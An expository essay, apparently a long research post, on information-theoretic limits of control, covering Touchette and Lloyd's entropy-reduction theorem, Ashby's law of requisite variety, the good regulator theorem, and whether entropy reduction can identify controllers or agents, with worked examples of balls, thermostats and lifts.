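A ball's position loses the same 5 bits of entropy whether the ball rolls to the bottom of a valley or a robot carries it there. But the robot has to find out where the ball is, while the slope works the same way wherever the ball starts. Touchette and Lloyd proved that a controller must have had information about the starting state if it removes more entropy than the same set of actions could remove without that information.

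### Open-loop and closed-loop control

*Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (Touchette, 2000) introduces the idea with a railway signalman. Two tracks merge at a junction that can connect only one of them at a time, so the signalman has to learn which track the next train is on. This takes 1 bit per train if both tracks are equally likely, and 3 bits if there are eight equally likely tracks. If every train comes from the same track, the signalman can set the junction once and leave it. He also needs no information if the junction lets trains through from both tracks without adjustment.

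In Touchette and Lloyd's model, the controller's state C determines its action, and the outcome Y depends on both that action and the starting state X. Control is open-loop if I(X;C), the information C carries about X, is zero, and closed-loop if it is positive. Closed-loop control in this sense does not require continuous feedback. A heater that reads the thermometer only once is closed-loop, because the amount of fuel it burns depends on the starting temperature. A controller that infers the present state from earlier data instead of measuring it is also closed-loop.

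Touchette and Lloyd prove that an open-loop controller cannot remove more entropy by choosing its action at random than by taking the best single action, because uncertainty about the action can only add to uncertainty about the outcome.

### The theorem and its proof

Let M, the open-loop maximum, be the largest entropy reduction that any one fixed action can produce from any distribution of starting states. Then

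H(X) − H(Y) ≤ M + I(X;C)

Lloyd published an early version of the theorem in 1989. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived it from the physical principle that a closed system conserves its total entropy. Their later proof needs only probability theory:

1. Consider only the runs in which the controller is in some particular state c. It performs the same action in all of them, so it is equivalent to an open-loop controller acting on a narrower range of starting states, whose entropy is H(X|C = c).
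2. No fixed action removes more than M bits from any distribution of starting states, including this one. So H(Y|C = c) ≥ H(X|C = c) − M.
3. Averaging over all the controller's states gives H(Y|C) ≥ H(X|C) − M.
4. Learning the controller's state cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|C). It follows that H(Y) ≥ H(X|C) − M.
5. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + M. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C), which completes the proof.

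The second step shows why M has to cover more than the original distribution of starting states: a sensor reading narrows that distribution, and an action may work much better on the narrowed one. Touchette illustrates this with an apparent counterexample in which a piston moves a particle in a box.

Suppose a particle is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, and a sensor shows only whether it is in the left or right half. One action pushes the particle to the far left if it is in the left half, but lets it move anywhere in the box if it is in the right half. The other action is the mirror image. By choosing the action that matches the sensor reading, the controller always sends the particle to one of the two ends, which removes 2 of the 3 bits of entropy. The theorem holds here because M is at least 2 bits. Once the sensor has shown that the particle is on the left, four positions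 remain, and the matching action removes all 2 bits of that uncertainty. If M were calculated from the original distribution alone, it would be only about 0.78 bits, and adding the sensor's 1 bit would give a limit of 1.78 bits, which the controller exceeds.

### A controller that flips one bit

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a controller either flips a single bit or leaves it alone. Neither action lowers entropy when applied without information about the bit's state. For example, always flipping a fair bit produces another fair bit. M is therefore zero, and the theorem reduces to H(X) − H(Y) ≤ I(X;C).

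If the controller has a sensor, it can flip the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. With a perfect sensor, the bit always ends as 0. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends as 1 exactly when the sensor is wrong, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.47 bits regardless of how the bit started.

| How the bit starts | Sensor | Information gathered, in bits | Entropy removed, in bits |
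|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 with even odds | Perfect | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 with even odds | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0 nine times in ten | Perfect | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0 nine times in ten | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0 ninety-nine times in a hundred | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.02 | −0.39 |

In the first three rows, the controller removes as much entropy as the theorem allows. In the fourth, it gathers 0.21 bits of information but removes no entropy. The sensor reads 1 on 18% of runs, and on half of those the bit is 0, so flipping it turns a 0 into a 1 as often as a 1 into a 0. In the last row, most readings of 1 are wrong, so the controller makes the final state less certain than the starting state.

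We can account for the waste exactly. Flipping a bit or leaving it alone never changes the uncertainty that remains once the controller's state is known, so H(Y|C) equals H(X|C). Subtracting H(Y) from H(X) then leaves

entropy reduction = I(X;C) − I(Y;C)

The last term is the information that the controller's state still carries about the outcome. In the fourth row it is 0.21 bits, which cancels all the information the sensor gathered. The outcome is almost certainly 0 after a sensor reading of 0, and about equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a reading of 1. Touchette and Lloyd prove a more general version of this result. If every action changes entropy by the same amount, a controller reaches the limit only when its final state is independent of the outcome.

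Entropy reduction can depend as much on how a controller uses its information as on how much it has. Suppose a room's deviation from 20 degrees and the error of its thermometer both follow bell curves of the same width. Each reading then provides half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that corrects the whole measured deviation removes no entropy, because it replaces the deviation with the thermometer's error, which is just as large on average. If it corrects only half of the measured deviation, the variance of the room's temperature halves and entropy falls by half a bit, equal to the information in the reading.

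### Guessing a five-bit string

*Proof Explained* applies the theorem to a guessing game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings, each equally likely, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the secret string. The player wants to minimize the entropy of the output.

The best a player who sees nothing can do is enter a fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. Entering 11111 makes 00000 twice as likely as before and rules out 11111, which lowers the entropy only slightly. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with 1s.

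| Digits the player sees | Entropy of the output, in bits | Entropy removed, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The first digit removes less than a tenth of a bit of entropy, while the fifth removes another 2.83 bits. The theorem, which people often describe as a limit of one bit of entropy per bit of information, allows this because the limit applies to the total amount of information. A player may be unable to use most of that information until the last piece arrives.

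An investigator who sees only the game's outputs can infer a minimum for how much information the player had. M is 1 bit here, which a player achieves by entering 11111 when the secret string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, because the output is then always 00000. An investigator who sees 2.17 bits of entropy disappear can subtract M and conclude that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information. That minimum is correct but far below the actual amount, since the player in this case saw four digits.

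An investigator who also sees the player's guesses can use H(Y|C) instead of H(Y), as in the third step of the proof, and raise the estimate to about 3.06 bits. Changing the starting states also helps. If every secret string ends in 1, the player who sees the first four digits always matches it and removes all 4 bits, which shows that the player had at least 3 bits of information. The estimate is better still if a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 other strings at random. No blind strategy can then lower entropy from any distribution of starting states, so M is zero, and the same perfect record shows that the player had at least 4 bits.

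The same arithmetic applies to the robot in the valley if we replace the ball with a cube, which does not roll. Suppose the cube is equally likely to be in any of 32 places on the slope, which is 5 bits of entropy, and the robot can reach into only one place and carry what it finds there to the bottom. If the robot chooses the place blindly, it can remove at most 1 bit, and it removes that much only when the cube is equally likely to start in that place or at the bottom. A robot that always succeeds removes all 5 bits, so it must have had at least 4 bits of information about where the cube was.

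### Keeping a chaotic system in place

In the examples so far, a controller could at least leave the entropy unchanged by doing nothing. Touchette and Lloyd also study a system whose entropy rises when left alone. The logistic map is a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new one:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

When r is 3.7825, repeating the rule produces chaotic motion. If x is about 0.7355, it stays the same, but any slight deviation from that value grows. The controller measures x and adjusts r slightly whenever the reading is close to this value.

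Touchette and Lloyd measured the entropy by following about 10,000 trajectories from different starting points. Entropy was low at first because the trajectories began close together. It rose steadily as they separated, and levelled off once they had spread over nearly the whole range. When the controller came on, entropy fell quickly and settled at a low value. In a separate run with a single trajectory, the instability returned as soon as the controller went off.

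Near the target, each fixed value of r that the controller can choose stretches the distance between neighbouring values by a factor of about 1.5 per step. This adds about 0.59 bits of entropy, so M is about −0.59 bits. A controller must therefore gather at least 0.59 bits of information at every step just to stop entropy from rising. While it keeps x in place, entropy does not fall from one step to the next, even though the theorem implies that the controller is using information.

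The theorem also predicts a limit on how precise the control can be. If the sensor can locate x only to within a certain interval, the controller can at best confine x to an interval about 1.5 times as wide. In simulations with a sensor of limited resolution, the controller came close to this limit for each of four target values but did not beat it. When the sensor had random noise instead, the controller did noticeably worse because it overcorrected, much as the heating controller does. The prediction is approximate because 1.5 is an average that does not apply when the values of x are extremely close together or fill the whole range.

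### What a large reduction proves

The theorem allows a firm conclusion only when entropy falls by more than the open-loop maximum. In that case, the controller's actions must have depended on the starting state. For example, earplugs muffle every sound in the same way. Noise-cancelling headphones also use a microphone to detect the incoming wave and play an inverted copy to cancel it. If the headphones narrow the range of sounds that reach the ear by more than any fixed setting could, the sound they play must carry information about the sound outside.

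Having information does not guarantee that a controller will reduce entropy. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five digits and always enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of information but never matches the secret string, and so removes no entropy. A player who sees none of the digits can do slightly better. *Proof Explained* points out that reducing entropy also requires actions suited to how the environment works, and leaves open whether a similar theorem could show that a controller has modelled this.

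A more serious weakness is that M depends on every available action, including those the controller never uses. Suppose we add a reset button to the game that turns any string into 00000. M is then 5 bits, so no result could prove that the player had seen the secret string, even if the player ignored the button and entered the right string every time. Similarly, if a robot could sweep the whole slope with a net, its success would not prove that it knew where the cube was. The theorem correctly does not count passive convergence as evidence of information use, but it can also fail to detect a controller that does use information.

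Leaving out irrelevant starting states can lower M. Touchette shows that, for a known controller and a known distribution of starting states, M only has to cover that distribution and the narrower ones left by each sensor reading. This doesn't lower M for the reset button, which works as well on the original distribution as on any other.

The result also depends on how the investigator separates the controller from its environment. Suppose we treat the force on the rolling ball as the controller's state. A constant push would shift every starting position by the same amount, so M would be zero. But if the valley is shaped so that the force is proportional to the ball's distance from the bottom, the force carries complete information about the ball's position. The slope then counts as a closed-loop controller that gathers 5 bits of information and removes 5 bits of entropy. The inequality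 holds however we divide the system, but it is evidence of sensing only if we have independent reason to think that C belongs to a device that could have acted differently.

Using information also differs from having a goal. If we rewire the one-bit controller to flip the bit when the sensor reads 0, it sends every bit to 1 instead of 0. The information and the entropy reduction stay the same, so we can't tell from either figure which value anybody wanted. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, and acknowledge that control requires more.

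### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees through changing weather has to deal with uncertainty about disturbances, even if it is certain where the room started. Ashby's law of requisite variety, the limit on regulators that he derived in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, applies to this case. It describes regulation as a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response by the regulator, and each entry is the resulting outcome. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then

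variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

where each variety is in bits.

Suppose the weather would leave a room anywhere from 0 to 7 whole degrees below its target of 20 degrees, and a heater can either stay off or add 4 degrees. The disturbances have a variety of 3 bits and the responses 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of variety must remain in the room's temperature. The heater reaches this minimum by switching on whenever the room would be at least 4 degrees too cold, which leaves it 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold. A heater that could also add 2 or 6 degrees would leave only two possible temperatures, and keeping the room exactly on target would take eight settings.

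Having enough settings is not sufficient, because the regulator must also match them to the disturbances. If the two-setting heater switches on at random, and all eight kinds of weather are equally likely, the entropy of the outcome rises from 3 bits to 3.5. Writing D for the disturbance and R for the response, we can express the law in terms of information:

H(Y) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The proof is the same as Touchette and Lloyd's, with the disturbance in place of the starting state and M equal to zero. For any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so H(Y|R) equals H(D|R), and H(Y) cannot be smaller than H(Y|R). The number of responses sets only an upper limit on I(D;R). For example, a regulator with two settings can carry at most 1 bit about the weather. If the walls are thick enough that several kinds of weather lead to the same temperature without heating, some outcomes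 repeat within a column, and the regulator needs less information.

A regulator can get this information before or after a disturbance affects the outcome. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow that keeps its blood at a steady temperature. A centre in its brain increases heat production, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold earlier, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby regard regulation that waits for an error as primitive and inferior, because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. But, as Kennaway noted, it can also oppose disturbances that the regulator does not measure.

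### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby also asked what a successful regulator must be like, defining success as making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The regulator's response and the state of the rest of the system together determine the outcome. Their good regulator theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum always makes the same response to the same state of the system. They call this regulator a model of the system in the sense that its responses are a function of the system's states.

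The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could choose the response leading to the more common outcome slightly more often and the other slightly less often. This would make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal and so lower their entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep just one of them without doing worse.

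Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish their conclusions that anyone designing a regulator must make a model, and that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must model its environment. A thermostat that chooses randomly between two identical radiators can regulate a room perfectly, although its responses are not a function of the room's state. Conant and Ashby call such regulators unnecessarily complex but accept that they exist, so the "every" in their title is too strong.

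Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, has a deeper objection, and calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen on a mathematical paper. People who make a model usually try to reconstruct a system's variables or structure from partial information, and the theorem does not show that a regulator does this. It does not even show that the regulator has any information about the system, because a function can give the same value for every input. If a reset button always produces the best outcome, the simplest optimal regulator presses it every time. This regulator is a model of the system by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it has no information about the system.

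Later versions try to repair the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect the outcome, whereas the original assumes that the system and the regulator determine it completely. Wentworth adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information can pass through the regulator, and gives a condition under which any optimal regulator of minimal size must build an internal model. Such a model is closer to what people usually mean by the word, but the result applies to fewer regulators.

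Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the word "every" but change what it means to have a model. In their version, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment. Suppose a heater warms a room by 1 degree per minute when it is on, and the room cools by 1 degree per minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it as it is at 20. Once the room is at 19 degrees with the heater on, it cycles through 20, 21, 20 and 19 degrees. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as the thermostat responds to each new temperature, and they remain true, although they are often less precise than the sensor reading would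 allow.

The general proof works the same way. A joint state consists of a state of the regulator and a state of its environment. Virgo and colleagues count a regulator as good if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the regulator and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer interprets each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. These beliefs stay true because the two never leave the set, and they imply that the regulator is achieving its goal because every joint state in the set is acceptable. The argument does not require the regulator to minimise entropy or to be as simple as possible.

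Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes, no matter how the door moves. The theorem covers this case as well as that of a detective who eliminates suspects one by one and whose beliefs depend on the evidence. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model. They also stress that the observer has to choose where the regulator ends and its environment begins, and what goal to attribute to the regulator.

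Virgo and colleagues suggest that the doorstop and the detective differ in how far each is intertwined with its environment, but they do not offer a measure of this. Mutual information is a partial measure. A doorstop with only one state carries no information about the door, so I(X;C) is zero and the doorstop cannot reduce entropy by more than the open-loop maximum. A detective who identifies the culprit among eight equally likely suspects has gained 3 bits, and can use them to arrest the culprit without relying on luck.

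## How the result depends on the variables and starting states chosen

The same process can reduce the entropy of one variable and increase the entropy of another. If a ball starts at one of 32 equally likely places on a slope, each a different distance from the bottom, and always rolls to the same point at the bottom, the entropy of its position falls from 5 bits to zero. But if the ball pulls thread off a reel as it rolls, the length of loose thread is zero at the start and has 32 equally likely values at the end, so the entropy of that length rises from zero to 5 bits.

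Before calculating H(X) − H(Y), an investigator has to choose a variable, the probabilities of the starting states, a grain (how finely the description tells states apart) and a time horizon (how long to wait before recording the outcome). Critics of the proposal can therefore object that a process reduces entropy only relative to the investigator's chosen description.

### How each choice changes the answer

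Changing the starting probabilities can reverse the sign of the entropy change, just as changing the variable can. The thermostat removes 3 bits when it brings sixteen equally likely temperatures to 19 or 20 degrees, but it adds 1 bit if the room always starts at exactly 20.

The grain has a more limited effect. Suppose the slope is 320 centimetres long, the ball is equally likely to start anywhere on it, and it stops somewhere in a patch 1 centimetre wide at the bottom.

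| Width of each division of the slope | Entropy of the start, in bits | Entropy of the outcome, in bits | Entropy reduction, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 centimetre | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 1 millimetre | 11.6 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Coarse divisions can understate the entropy reduction. Finer ones reveal more of it until they are as narrow as the spread of outcomes. Beyond that, they raise the starting and final entropies by the same amount, so the reduction stays the same. If the ball always stops at exactly the same point, however, the reduction keeps growing without limit as the divisions get finer.

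The time horizon matters most when the system never settles. For example, a bead that starts from rest and slides without friction along an upside-down cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel, takes the same time to reach the bottom from any height. If the bead starts at one of 32 equally likely places, its position has zero entropy when it reaches the bottom, and an investigator who recorded the outcome then would find a reduction of 5 bits. But the bead's speed at the bottom depends on where it started, so when it stops momentarily on the far side, it is again in one of 32 places and the reduction has disappeared.

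Even real convergence does not last forever. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint points out that if a house, its builders and their supplies were sealed in a chamber for long enough, the power would run out and everything would decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an external source of power or specifying a time by which the system should have reached its target. Both are sensible, but they add to the description without removing a choice from it.

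### Where the ball's entropy goes

As the ball settles, friction turns its energy into heat, the disorderly motion of molecules in the slope, the air and the ball. Suppose, unrealistically, that these molecules start in one of about a million (2²⁰) equally likely arrangements, whatever the ball's position. If nothing enters or leaves the system, the same event has three different entropy reductions.

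| What the description covers | Entropy of the start, in bits | Entropy of the outcome, in bits | Entropy reduction, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball's position | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The molecules that take up the heat | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| The complete microscopic state | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The last row follows from the reversibility of the laws. Complete states never merge, so 2²⁵ possible starts must lead to 2²⁵ different outcomes. The ball is at the bottom in all of them, so the molecules must differ. The information about where the ball began is now in the molecules, where nobody could recover it in practice.

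Physicists call the entropy of the complete state fine-grained entropy. *The Physics of Information* explains that it stays constant because of Liouville's theorem. According to this theorem, a set of possible states may change shape as it evolves, but it keeps the same volume in the space of all positions and momenta.

The entropy reduction is always zero for a closed system with a complete description, even if the system contains a thermostat or a team of builders. Enlarging the system does not avoid this result. Touchette and Lloyd note that we can always treat an open system as part of a closed one by adding variables, although these need not correspond to anything physical. The entropy proposal can therefore apply only to part of a system or to a summary of it.

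Flint's definition requires a closed system to move from a large set of configurations to a small one. Flint insists on describing the whole physical system, down to the atoms of a computer running a program. But by Liouville's theorem, a large set of complete states cannot evolve into a smaller set. The definition therefore works only if a "configuration" leaves something out, such as how fast the atoms are moving.

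### Blurring the description

A real ball produces far more than 5 bits of entropy in its surroundings. If it weighs 100 grams and drops a metre, it releases about 1 joule of heat, which at room temperature raises the thermodynamic entropy by about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. This figure is so much larger because thermodynamic entropy is coarse-grained: it counts every arrangement of molecules consistent with the new temperature, including the overwhelming majority that the ball could not have produced from any of its starting places. Nobody can measure molecules well enough to rule those arrangements out.

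Physicists call this deliberate blurring coarse-graining, and Josiah Willard Gibbs illustrated it with ink stirred into water. Stirring does not change the volume of the ink, but it draws the ink into threads too fine to see, until the water looks evenly grey. An observer who ignores fine detail will say the ink has spread through the whole glass.

Entropy can rise or fall depending on how we group states into cells. Noorbala (2014), in *On the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, considers a set of states that changes shape but keeps its volume, and estimates its entropy by counting the grid cells it touches. On a square grid that suits the initial shape, the count rises from 16 to 27, so entropy increases by about 0.8 bits. The same motion lowers the count from 40 to 27 on a curved grid that suits the final shape, so entropy decreases by about 0.6 bits.

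Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, concluded that a change in entropy that appears only because of coarse-graining has no physical significance. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) argues, however, that even if people choose the grain because their instruments are imprecise, the rise in entropy at that grain is still a substantial physical fact. Noorbala's example is compatible with this view because each grid gives a definite answer, but it shows that a change in entropy tells us little about a process if somebody chose the grid to fit the result.

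The entropies of a system's parts do not always add up to the entropy of the whole. According to *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019), the entropies of both parts of a closed system can rise while the entropy of the whole stays constant. This happens when the parts become correlated, because each part then carries information about the other that their separate entropies leave out.

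### Demons, memories and refrigerators

The ball's lost entropy ends up as heat, but entropy can also move into a memory. Daniel C shows this with Maxwell's demon in an essay on optimisation under reversible laws. A molecule in the chamber where the demon collects the gas may have started there, or the demon may have let it in. Reversible laws require these two histories to end in different complete states, so if the gas looks the same in both, the demon's memory must differ. The memory therefore gains at least as much entropy as the gas loses.

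A demon with a finite memory eventually has to erase it. Erasing a bit sends both of its possible values to the same value, so the difference between them has to be preserved somewhere else. According to Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing a random bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Touchette and Lloyd apply the principle to open-loop control. If a controller starts with no information about a system and lowers the system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and its environment must rise by at least as much.

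When a controller lowers one variable's entropy, whether entropy must rise elsewhere depends on what information the controller already has when measurement starts. Suppose a robot already has a correct record of which of 32 places contains a cube. The cube's position and the record each have an entropy of 5 bits, but their combined entropy is also only 5 bits because they always match. When the robot moves the cube to the bottom of the slope, the position's entropy falls to zero and the record's stays at 5 bits, so in principle nothing else has to gain entropy. But an investigator who started measuring before the robot looked for the cube would have seen the entropy of the robot's memory rise from zero to 5 bits.

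Taylor's tutorial *Control, Perception, and Entropy* argues on similar grounds that a control system is a cooling system. A system can reduce entropy in one place only by exporting it, which requires a flow of energy from outside. Living things get this energy ultimately from the sun and export entropy in their waste. A refrigerator keeps its contents cold by using electricity to move heat into the kitchen. Taylor imagines an observer who pushes a set of moving balls into a chosen pattern and keeps correcting them. The observer's ability to perceive the balls' positions and speeds limits how far he or she can reduce their entropy.

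The comparison explains why control takes energy and depends on accurate sensing. It doesn't help identify controllers, though, because the slope also exports entropy, and a cup of tea cools without any control system.

Taylor also emphasises that the observer decides which states count as orderly. A bundle of glass fibres with scrambled ends will make one particular jumble of dots look like a straight line, so people at opposite ends will disagree about whether the pattern is orderly. They can still agree about entropy reduction. If a machine turns every starting pattern into that jumble, both will find that the Shannon entropy falls to zero, provided that they can both make out every dot. Relabelling the states does not change the entropy unless it also merges some of them.

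### Variables that always reset to zero

Adding irrelevant variables causes more trouble than relabelling. Flint does not count moving billiard balls as an optimizing system. But if we include in our description twenty switches under the table, each of which springs back to "off" when turned on, there are about a million times as many possible starting configurations and no more final ones. By adding enough variables like these, we can make any system look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

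The same problem arises more naturally with a computer program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 binary digits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the program removes 8 bits of entropy. With 64 digits it removes 64 bits, though the task does not seem eight times as difficult.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a related problem with a score that compares each outcome's value with that of the worst outcome. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring can change the score.

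Dummy variables distort entropy reduction less than they distort a count of configurations. If the switches are always off at the start, they add nothing to H(X), however many there are. They contribute 20 bits only if people turn them on and off at random. In that case, the switches do converge, and the mistake is to attribute their convergence to the billiard balls. When two parts of a system are independent at both the start and the end, their entropy reductions add up, so we can report 20 bits for the switches and a separate figure for the balls. The program is a harder case because all its digits belong to the variable that it resets.

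### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader argument about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs to pursue that goal. They argue that we must make a further choice before we can tell whether a system meets each condition, and that these choices together make up a reference frame.

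Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of either the person or the surroundings. The source of an action is also open to interpretation. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could say that the wall performs the action of falling, although it seems better to attribute the action to the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues also cite a method for finding agents in causal models, and its results depend on which variables the model includes.

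Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Being indifferent between all outcomes is a goal that fits any behaviour, a problem known to researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour. A device that heats a room when it is cold changes its output with its input, but it also follows one rule that never changes. Whether we count it as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we consider meaningful.

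Abel and colleagues make a good case that an investigator needs a frame, but they go further and call the choice arbitrary. The need to choose a frame doesn't show that all frames are equally good. They themselves leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, and mention Dennett's idea of treating a system as an agent when doing so is most useful. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. Observers on a train and on a platform measure different speeds for the same ball, but a simple rule converts one speed into the other. There is no such rule for agency, because Abel and colleagues have not yet defined frames mathematically.

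### What could settle the description

We can limit the choice by preferring simple variables. This rules out the switches under the billiard table, which make the description longer without helping to predict where the balls will stop. It doesn't clearly rule out Noorbala's curved grid, because each grid looks complicated when described in terms of the other. We would first have to agree on a language for measuring simplicity.

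Daniel C proposes algorithmic entropy as a measure that depends less on the observer. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a single state, so it requires no probabilities. The choice of programming language affects it, but supposedly not by much for realistic computers. The investigator still has to choose how finely to describe the state.

Algorithmic entropy also does not measure convergence. Suppose thousands of locks each have their own random 40-digit code, and a locksmith resets them all to one new random 40-digit code. The Shannon entropy of a lock's code falls from about 133 bits to zero. But the new code has no more pattern than the old ones, so its algorithmic entropy is about the same.

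Another approach is to include only the starting states that somebody can bring about. *Thermodynamics as Control Theory* (2014) treats thermodynamics as a theory of which changes people can cause using a fixed list of operations. Jaynes similarly argues that the range of microscopic states compatible with an experimenter's settings measures "the degree of control of the experimenter over the microstate". This gives the starting range a physical basis, but the range can vary with the experimenter's equipment. If opening a window can bring a room to any of eight temperatures, a thermostat that always returns it to 20 degrees removes up to 3 bits of entropy. Somebody with a portable cooler might reach sixteen temperatures and find a reduction of up to 4 bits. The result also depends on how often each person tries each temperature.

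Instruments can determine the grain in much the same way. *The correlation production in thermodynamics* (2018) regards the limited resolution of real measurements as the physical origin of coarse-graining, and *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) holds that the proper choice of entropy depends on how people measure the system. Noorbala would also restrict the variables to those we can measure. For a gas, these are positions and momenta, which Noorbala thinks are special because of decoherence, a process in which contact with the surroundings makes some properties of a quantum system behave classically. This restriction counts against the curved grid, but it excludes neither the ball's position nor the length of its thread, since both are easy to measure.

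A different kind of reply compares the process with a baseline in which the suspected controller is absent. If the starting states are the same in both cases, H(X) cancels out:

difference in entropy reduction = H(Y without the controller) − H(Y with the controller)

Dummy variables cancel too, because they reset to zero either way. But the investigator must now decide what "absent" means. Suppose an unheated room would finish the day at one of eight equally likely temperatures. Compared with this baseline, a thermostat that always brings the room to 20 degrees removes 3 bits of entropy. If we disconnect the thermostat but leave the furnace running, the room might always reach 30 degrees. The outcome then has no entropy with or without the thermostat, so the thermostat removes 0 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows a similar choice, since its baseline can be what we expect if nobody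 acts or if somebody takes a default action.

Finally, a defender could accept that entropy reduction is relative but deny that this is a problem. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* takes this position, saying that nobody can quantify the work an optimisation process does without specifying the possible configurations, their probabilities and the objectives. Once two investigators agree on these, they can check each other's results. This is a good defence of entropy reduction as a measurement, but a less convincing one of its use to decide whether something is a controller, because almost any process narrows its outcomes under a suitable description. Investigators should at least choose the description before seeing the results and test it on new cases.

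Researchers who use entropy reduction as a sign of control have to decide which variable to study, how likely each starting state is, how long to wait and what to replace the controller with. Suppose that a furnace's fuel tank is full every morning and that the room starts at one of eight equally likely temperatures. The thermostat brings the room to 20 degrees and burns more fuel on colder days, so the entropy of the temperature falls by 3 bits while the entropy of the fuel level rises by 3 bits. Both variables are simple, easy to measure and open to intervention. We study the temperature rather than the fuel level because we already think the thermostat is there to control the temperature.

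## Goal-directed behaviour that does not reduce entropy

A lift in an eight-storey building starts each trip from one of eight equally likely floors. A passenger presses one of the eight buttons, also with equal odds and regardless of where the lift is, and the lift always goes to the floor requested. The entropy of its position is 3 bits both before and after the trip, so H(X) − H(Y) is zero. If the lift went back to the ground floor between trips, each trip would raise the entropy from zero to 3 bits, even though the lift would still always reach the requested floor.

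The lift is a counterexample to the claim that entropy reduction is necessary for control. Samengo defended that claim by saying that goal-directed agents reach one final state from many starting points. This is true of trips to any one floor, but passengers want to go to different floors.

### Taking the goal into account

Let G be the goal value, which here is the floor the passenger requests. Anyone who knows G can predict where the lift will stop, so H(Y|G) is zero. The total entropy reduction is zero because

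H(X) − H(Y) = [H(X) − H(Y|G)] − I(Y;G)

If the goal is independent of the starting state, the term in brackets is the average entropy reduction when the goal is known. The last term is the information that the outcome carries about the goal. For the lift, both terms are 3 bits. Responding to the goal lowers H(X) − H(Y), as it did for the thermostat whose occupant kept changing the setting.

Measuring the error, Y − G, also takes the goal into account. Before a trip, the lift can be anywhere from seven floors below the requested floor to seven above it, and the entropy of this difference is about 3.7 bits. After the trip, the entropy is zero. The table compares the working lift with four faulty ones.

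| What the lift does | Entropy reduction, in bits | Information about the goal in the outcome, in bits | Entropy of the final error, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the floor requested | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stops one floor too high, or on the roof if the passenger presses 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Treats the buttons as if they were in reverse order | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Stops at a random floor | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Always goes to the first floor | 3 | 0 | 3 |

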